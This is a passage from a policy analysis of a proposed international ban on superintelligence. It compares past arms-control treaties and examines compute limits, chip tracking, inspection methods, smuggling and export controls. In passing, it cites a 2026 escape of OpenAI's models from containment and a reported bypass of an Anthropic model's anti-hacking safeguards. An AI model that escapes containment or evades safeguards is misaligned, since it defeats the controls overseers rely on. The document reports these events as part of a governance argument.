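The penalties so far have been light. In late 2025 Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The European Union's sanctions over chemical weapons covered 25 people and six companies at the time. Such penalties are unlikely to sway a government that has accepted the losses of a major war.

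Inspection also needs money, so an inspectorate can become weaker without anyone deciding to weaken the treaty. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general warned that it might have to cut core activities, including its work in Syria, because members were paying their dues late. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* names the United States in particular among the late payers.

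### The nuclear bargain

The NPT treats its members unequally. The five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them but promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

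In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, although dozens have the money and skill to build them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, concludes from this and other evidence that the treaty probably helped. The contrast with Kennedy's figures is weak evidence by itself, because he was describing a danger rather than making a careful forecast, and because some countries gave up nuclear ambitions when an ally pressed them to or promised to defend them.

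IAEA inspections at first concentrated on whether states were misusing the nuclear material they had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for one weapon, and experts later thought that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The agency then began to look for undeclared facilities as well, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers in the more than 130 countries that have accepted it. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

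Even with these gaps, CSIS finds that no country has built nuclear weapons while under NPT inspection. North Korea got them by leaving the treaty. It had joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in under a full agreement until 1992. The inspectors helped expose activities it had concealed, and it complained that their agency was a tool of the United States. The NPT allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it believes extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea used this right to leave in 2003, then went more than three years without inspectors before its first nuclear test in October 2006.

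The treaty had given other countries warning, since the expulsion of inspectors and the withdrawal made clear what was coming. But the NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so other governments have to decide whether to impose sanctions or use force. They could not agree on anything strong enough to stop North Korea's programme, and the country's ability to devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery made an attack very dangerous even before it had a bomb.

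The states most able to enforce the NPT have also kept less of their side of the bargain. The treaty's May 2026 review conference ended without an agreed statement, as did those of 2015 and 2022. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest failure to a deadlock over Iran. The drafters had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired that February. The two countries held about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026). The NPT has survived these failures, but they make it easier for a country accused of cheating to portray enforcement as strong states disarming weak ones.

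### Do treaties change behaviour or attract the willing?

Sceptics argue that the NPT gets credit for restraint it did not cause, because the countries that join are those that do not want nuclear weapons anyway. Suppose that 90 countries each have a 1% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, and ten others each have a 7% chance. If only the 90 join a treaty, members will start programmes at a seventh of the rate of non-members, even if the treaty has no effect.

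This problem affects most of the statistical research. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* compares 13 studies, of which six associate the treaty with less proliferation and seven find mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies have few cases to work with, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a few events can change a result.

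Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with screening, in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the NPT in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. They put the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. The method cannot fully account for ambitions that governments hide, but Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Together with the cases in which inspectors exposed cheating, this makes it more likely than not that the NPT restrained some countries that would otherwise have pursued nuclear weapons.

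The record of treaties in general is less encouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 best. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment and other matters showed no measurable effect overall. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary of the lessons for governments, team members Poirier and Hoffman report that outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties, such as fines on countries or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

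Supporters of coercion can fairly cite this finding, but the same objection about screening applies, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The review also covers few arms-control treaties in depth, and the penalties it studies are far milder than air strikes, so it provides little evidence about force. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals are closer to what the review supports.

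The finding on transparency seems to conflict with the value of nuclear inspections. The likely explanation is that reports on a country's conduct change little unless somebody acts on them. IAEA reports on Iran led to sanctions, whereas a poor report to a human rights committee may have no consequences for a government.

Two other results favour norms. Treaties had larger measured effects when researchers evaluated them soon after signing than after they had gained legal force, and Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the negotiations themselves may matter more than later enforcement. Treaties negotiated by small groups of countries also did better than those with hundreds of participants. Both patterns may have other causes. For example, small groups often consist of like-minded countries. Still, the patterns suggest starting an AI ban with the few states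 that host frontier developers.

### How AI compares with the four cases

Frontier AI today resembles recombinant DNA research in 1974 in that few organisations can do the work and some of their own scientists are warning of its dangers. The main difference is that one public agency paid for most of the biology, while private investors pay for frontier AI and expect a return. A commercial race like the one that weakened the biologists' norm in 1977 is already under way in AI, on a far larger scale. Genentech's artificial gene also shows how quickly a company with a strong incentive can find a method the rules do not cover.

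Biologists could also test their fears in small, contained steps and relax the rules as the results came in. Regulators of superintelligence would find this harder, because the tests themselves could be dangerous if containment is as weak as the 2026 escape of OpenAI's models suggests. A pause with no clear way to end would have to last much longer than the one Berg proposed.

Research on algorithms is more like biological weapons work. It depends more on skilled people than on conspicuous buildings, and much of it also has harmless uses. A frontier training run is now easier to find than a germ laboratory because of the chips and electricity it needs. If better algorithms make small data centres sufficient, that will no longer be true, and a treaty without inspectors could fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did, through false suspicion as well as cheating.

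The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for inspecting private industry, because companies around the world let international inspectors into working plants. But the world can survive partial compliance with it. Assad's hidden chemical bombs threatened people within their reach, whereas a single hidden project that produced an uncontrollable superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an AI ban everywhere.

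Nuclear weapons are the closest match to dangerous AI, because both depend on a scarce physical input and could greatly strengthen a state that builds them. But AI is harder to control in some ways. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but the chips that train a banned model are the same as those that train a permitted one. There is also little experience of verification outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major agreements on other weapons since the Second World War that required it, and states have abandoned one of them. North Korea took more than three years to test a bomb after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while an AI project might need months. A bomb does no harm until someone uses it, so deterrence can still work after a country has built one, and the treaty can count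 as a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons. Building superintelligence may itself be fatal, so a ban on it could fail with the first violation.

The origins of the NPT give some reason to hope that rivals can cooperate on a ban. After China's first nuclear test surprised them in 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a treaty to stop other countries from following. But that treaty let the two keep their own nuclear weapons, while the United States and China would have to accept a ban on superintelligence for themselves.

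## What would an enforceable treaty contain, and could cheating be detected?

The most detailed draft of a ban would make the United States and China jointly responsible for enforcing it on themselves and everyone else. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The researchers call their numbers best guesses, and they accepted in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign.

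### A council of two

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date. The director-general could tighten a compute limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other members could propose amendments, and any amendment both council members agreed on would take effect for all members.

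An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Most decisions needed only a majority. A council of two is quicker and reflects where frontier AI is built, but it weakens inspection where it matters most, because a challenge inspection would need the consent of both members and either could block a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, gives the accused state no right of refusal. However, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

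Both countries would still gather their own intelligence, and each would probably take a veto as a sign of guilt. But suspicion is a poor basis for punishing a nuclear power. If the council approves a visit, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The host may object to individual inspectors and need not accept more than 20 such visits a year.

### Limits on training and on chips

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

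These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed limit. People could keep using them, since many are freely available and nobody can recall them. The draft also prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, to stop anyone from greatly improving existing models.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same prohibition at 10^24 FLOP before the MIRI draft did, with regulation from 10^21. It relied on states to report their own hardware, left the creation of an inspection agency to later talks and had no article restricting research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that set a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One of the two highest limits came from a 2025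 plan by Miotti and others. This thousandfold range among supporters of a ban suggests that nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and MIRI responds to the uncertainty by starting with a low limit.

Authorities can enforce limits on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to go into a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work.

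The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. If training uses half of their full speed, sixteen H100s provide

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

The time needed for a training run is then

- for 10^22 FLOP, about 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or two weeks
- for 10^24 FLOP, about 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or four years.

The owner of an unregistered cluster could thus cross the lower threshold in two weeks but would have to run it continuously for years to reach the prohibited level. The MIRI draft gives half these times because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on H100s.

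Governments would have 120 days to register all such clusters. Under the drafters' timetable, inspectors would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the search for the smallest would continue into the second year. Most chips are in a few large data centres, so the early steps would cover most of the world's computing power, but the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the rest.

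New chips would be supervised from the factory to the data centre, and any factory that could not be supervised in this way would have to stop making them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Even a sale of equipment between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could declare that it accepts the rules and inspections, as it already does for nuclear technology without being a party to the NPT.

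Non-parties would still have the chips they already own. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that these would matter less as they wore out and became obsolete. Members would also have to stop their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or equipping banned research abroad. MIRI concedes that a non-party could in theory make up for a lack of chips with better algorithms, but expects this to take many years.

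### Why the draft restricts research as well

Better algorithms are also a problem among the members themselves. The amount of training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years after the treaty began would achieve what once took

10^24 × 3^5 = 243 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is more than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the 2025 American bill. A developer could comply fully with the treaty and still build a far more capable model every year.

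Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but to offset three years of progress they would have to cut the limit of 16 unmonitored chips by a factor of 27, to about 0.6 of an H100. A few years later, inspectors would be monitoring home computers, which the drafters consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

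The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and methods of training a model across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Each member would have to set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalise those who break them.

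Such a ban could be useful even if some people evaded it. If it slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual rate, algorithms would improve about fourfold over five years instead of 243-fold. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, since most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and progress might fall by less than effort if the people who continued were unusually able.

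### Entering, leaving and ending the agreement

The drafters outline a gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information about their data centres and warn each other of large training runs. They would then test verification methods while negotiating the limits, before the full agreement took effect. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to comply if the other does, small steps let each see the other comply before much is at stake. But they also leave time for algorithms to improve and for governments to hide chips.

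A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, but a government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. In that case the clause depends on the threat of force in Article XII. The commentary mentions stronger safeguards that the draft omits, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would still work after a country had stopped cooperating, but few governments would want a rival to be able to shut off their chips.

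The agreement has no end date. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work. The drafters would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting these conditions could take decades, and none of them are in the articles themselves. In practice, the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could prolong the ban indefinitely.

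### Watching the chips that everyone knows about

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They judge the first two tasks technically feasible today. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC does nearly all the advanced manufacturing. A secret factory for frontier chips is unrealistic for now, although China is building its own supply chain.

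Cutting power to the chips would enforce the treaty, but it would also stop people from using existing AI, which the treaty is supposed to allow. Inspectors would prefer to verify that chips are running existing models and not training new ones. Methods for doing this differ greatly in how soon governments could rely on them.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Declared chips stay in place, and idle ones stay off | Usable now, if the host gives access |
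| Sales and factory records | Who bought the chips | Usable now, with gaps for resold and smuggled chips |
| Satellites | Where large data centres are | Usable now for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more |
| Electricity records | Which sites draw a large, steady load | Usable now, if utilities cooperate |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Whether a secret project exists | Usable now, but of unknown reliability |
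| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared work explains what the chips did | Needs development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it has computed | Two to five years for versions that could resist a capable state |

The last estimate comes from a 2024 study cited by the MIRI drafters, who in late 2025 knew of no significant progress since. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about the long run in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough alone. Three rely on people and could start soon. The other three rely on devices, which cheaters could probably circumvent until engineers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,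 likewise found that most methods needed years of work, but that physical access could often take their place. There is a precedent in the United States, where government inspectors have been permanently on site at nuclear power stations since 1978.

Device-based methods mostly involve checking an operator's declaration of every job its chips have run. Inspectors rerun a sample of these jobs on a computer that both sides trust, and use power meters to check that the declared jobs account for all the chips' time. The operator passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a banned training run.

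The margin for error is very small. Ten thousand H100s running at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations a year. If inspectors could not account for 1% of those operations, they could miss a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a gap of 0.1% would be enough to hide a run of that size.

One way around the problem is to make training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method, which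 records a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a site. The operator must later show that its declared work matches the record. Inspectors would not have to examine individual chips, but the method applies only to data centres they already know about.

A more serious difficulty is that AI models may now advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. In August 2025, the MIRI drafters judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do this, so it made sense to concentrate on training. But METR's November 2026 estimate suggests that AI now speeds up Anthropic's own development considerably. A treaty signed today would have to check what models are working on as well as whether anyone is training them. Developers already screen requests for help with biological weapons, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign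 inspector that the screening covers everything would be much harder.

### Finding the chips that nobody has declared

The weakest point is finding existing chips that someone wants to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites and used public sources alone. Governments could trace many more by demanding sales records, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Some of these may be in China, where the MIRI drafters think smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s.

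Whether anyone could find them depends mainly on how many are in one place. The training times below again assume half capacity. The signs are those that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for sites that their owners don't try to hide.

| H100s at one site | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks | Very large building and power supply |
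| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months | Cooling towers unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 6 years | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 months | 64 years | None; the site fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | None |

In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips.

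The smallest number of chips that satellites can reliably find is therefore more than 600 times the treaty's limit of 16. A cheat with 1,000 chips would fall within that gap and could complete a prohibited run in about three weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same cheat six years, so the gap matters much less if the dangerous level is far above the legal one, which is the best argument for a low limit. The treaty also depends heavily on the research ban, because after five years of unrestricted progress, a three-week run on those chips could achieve what takes more than 10^26 FLOP now.

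Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They caution that the estimate for undisguised sites rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better than the public evidence suggests. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings, since a secret data centre still needs a supply of chips. Tracking is a sound approach for chips not yet made, but it comes too late for chips whose location is already unknown.

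Informants may be more useful than satellites for detecting cheating. The draft treaty offers asylum to informants and their families, and makes it a violation to punish them. Scher would also pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI drafters are hesitant because governments might see such rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

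Informants are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 200 staff would then have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, but one with 20 staff only 18%. In reality, shared loyalty or fear would lower both figures. Automation would also make exposure less likely. Scher observes that once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any human experts, which leaves fewer people to inform on it.

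### Many small sites instead of one large one

A cheater could spread its chips across several buildings to avoid detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. It cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundred times less data exchange between chips than before, and warns that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. Such improvements would also undermine the plan to prevent training by slowing the connections between chips.

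This objection is much stronger for small training runs than for large ones. Suppose that a cheater uses clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, and loses no efficiency by separating them. Four clusters could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and no inspectorate could be sure of finding them. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 400 clusters, containing roughly $200 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. A state could afford that, but it would have to buy the chips unnoticed, staff and maintain hundreds of sites, and keep them exchanging data for a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a similar scheme, in which consumer internet connections link clusters of this size while the authorities actively search for them.

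The draft guards against distributed training by capping the memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed, which limits the size of the model each site can hold, and by banning research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses what governments could do if these measures were not enough. They could lower the limit on cluster size, which would require more intrusive inspections; ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which a skilled cheat might disguise; or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Distributed training makes the limit of 10^24 FLOP easier to break than it looks, though it does not make a treaty pointless. The limit has to be far enough below the dangerous level that some cheating would not reach it.

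### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

Secret work on algorithms threatens the same margin, and it needs far less hardware than a frontier training run. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. It found that researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or with about 10^21 FLOP in total. Both figures are below the MIRI draft's limits, so someone could make such a discovery without using a monitored chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

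A researcher eventually needs a bigger, more visible cluster, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements help only at scale. If that cluster is monitored, inspectors can check its training code for methods unpublished before the ban. The small number of relevant experts also helps inspectors. The MIRI drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Agencies could interview many of these people and keep track of where they work.

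Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, from auditors inside companies to sting operations, but is unsure how well they would work together. Automated review of a company's code could eventually supplement informants and interviews, if the reviewing AI is hard to fool and inspectors can be sure it sees all the code. These methods would probably stop OpenAI or DeepSeek from continuing their research openly. They offer much less protection against a government that has a small team working inside a military base, and in that case Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

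### Inspection without espionage

Inspectors who can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model may also learn how to build one. A leak would cost the company money, and it would also bring superintelligence closer if a better algorithm reached people willing to use it. Military and intelligence agencies have their own data centres, which they will not want foreigners to enter.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would read code and data under supervision and could not take away any storage devices. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would use devices that report only whether a site had complied. That would protect secrets better, but those devices are not ready yet. Until they are, governments must choose between letting inspectors see more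 than they need and accepting weaker evidence.

The draft's technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, to help their intelligence services reach their own conclusions. Under the earlier version of the treaty, the inspectorate would have kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The change makes sense for two rivals who do not trust an international agency to judge the other. But both countries could then study a French or Indian developer's code, while the developer's own government would have no right to see American or Chinese code.

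## What pressure short of force could be applied?

Inspectors can find a hidden data centre, but they cannot close it. If the government responsible refuses to act, or never joined the treaty, other governments have to give it a reason to comply. They could withhold chips, restrict trade and finance, offer rewards or prosecute the people involved. Only withholding chips has been tried on a large scale against a rival's AI industry.

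### Withholding chips

An export control forbids companies from selling a product abroad without a government licence. Export controls suit AI because few companies make the essential products. Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI processors, according to Gizmodo, and it relies on TSMC's factories, which rely on ASML's machines. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that the United States and its allies also control many lesser-known inputs. American law covers some goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer.

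In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later it tightened the rules, partly to stop Nvidia from selling China chips designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used one of these chips, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models.

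The United States then loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). A rule published in the Federal Register the next month caps sales of each such chip to China at half the volume shipped to users in the United States. By the end of May the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Hardly any of the approved chips reached China. Beijing objected to the purchases, and Brookings reports that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May. A Commerce official described shipments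 in July as very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

Chinese companies could meanwhile rent computing power in countries such as Singapore. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". One H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a company could still rent around 750 of them. At half capacity, these would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit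 in MIRI's draft treaty, in about a month. The American rule is meant to preserve a lead, and governments would have to tighten it a great deal to enforce a ban.

### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales per dealer, giving a median of about 700,000.

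The agreement between the two sets of evidence is weaker support than it seems, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, either. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs records provide separate evidence. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. He conceded to a Senate committee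 on 3 December that it happens, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German market report.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the controls depend on sellers knowing where a chip ends up and who uses it, but give them no way to find out. Nvidia has software that could indicate which country a chip is in, but opposes a bill that would require such checks. China also has no reason to help. Reselling the chips is legal there, and buyers pay perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If China joined a ban, its police and customs officers would be looking for the same smugglers, so a joint system could probably do more than one-sided controls have.

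However, a ban can tolerate far fewer leaks to a country that stayed outside it than a policy of staying ahead of that country can. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could complete a prohibited run in about three weeks, is 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Export controls could keep a rival's industry small and still fail to stop one determined project.

### Did the controls slow China or teach it to make chips?

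US export controls appear to have both slowed China's chip production and limited its AI developers' computing power. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, concluded in July 2025 that restrictions on chipmaking tools had significantly slowed the growth of China's chip production (AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*). Chinese developers also have less computing power than their American competitors, which Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee, attributes partly to the controls, but also to weaker domestic chips and far less capital. Because a shortage of money would have held Chinese developers back even without American policy, it is hard to say how many months the controls have delayed them.

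Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese suppliers would have half the country's AI chip market in 2026. Tech Policy Press argues that Huawei benefited most because the controls protected it from foreign competition. But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022 and has discouraged imports, so American policy cannot explain the whole change. Even with a larger share of a restricted market, Chinese suppliers may provide too few chips. Huawei's planned output for 2025 was prone to defects and divided among many developers, which made large training runs difficult.

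In the long run, controlling chipmaking equipment matters more for enforcing a ban than controlling chips. A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, but without advanced tools it will struggle to replace chips that wear out. Export controls also become less effective with use. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and each year of progress by Chinese toolmakers will leave a future coalition with less to withhold.

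### Withholding a model

The US government has used export law to restrict access to AI models. In a letter on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which Bloomberg saw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order and adds that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening.

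Lutnick's letter gave no detailed reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, but it thought the weakness was too minor to justify a recall. On 26 June the government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

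A government can thus take a frontier model off the market within hours, without a new law or a court hearing. Whether the order would have survived a legal challenge is uncertain. The Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not forbid Anthropic from training models. Used to enforce a ban, this kind of control would reach companies under American jurisdiction and foreigners who depend on their products, but not a foreign developer with its own chips and models.

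The episode also showed foreign customers that they could lose access overnight. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" (The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*). Like the chip controls, the episode gave other countries a reason to build their own technology instead of buying it.

### Sanctions on trade and finance

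Governments can also restrict a country's trade beyond AI, freeze its assets or cut off its banks. They can threaten foreign companies that keep dealing with it, which stops some of the trade from moving elsewhere. They hope the country will give up its AI project to end the losses.

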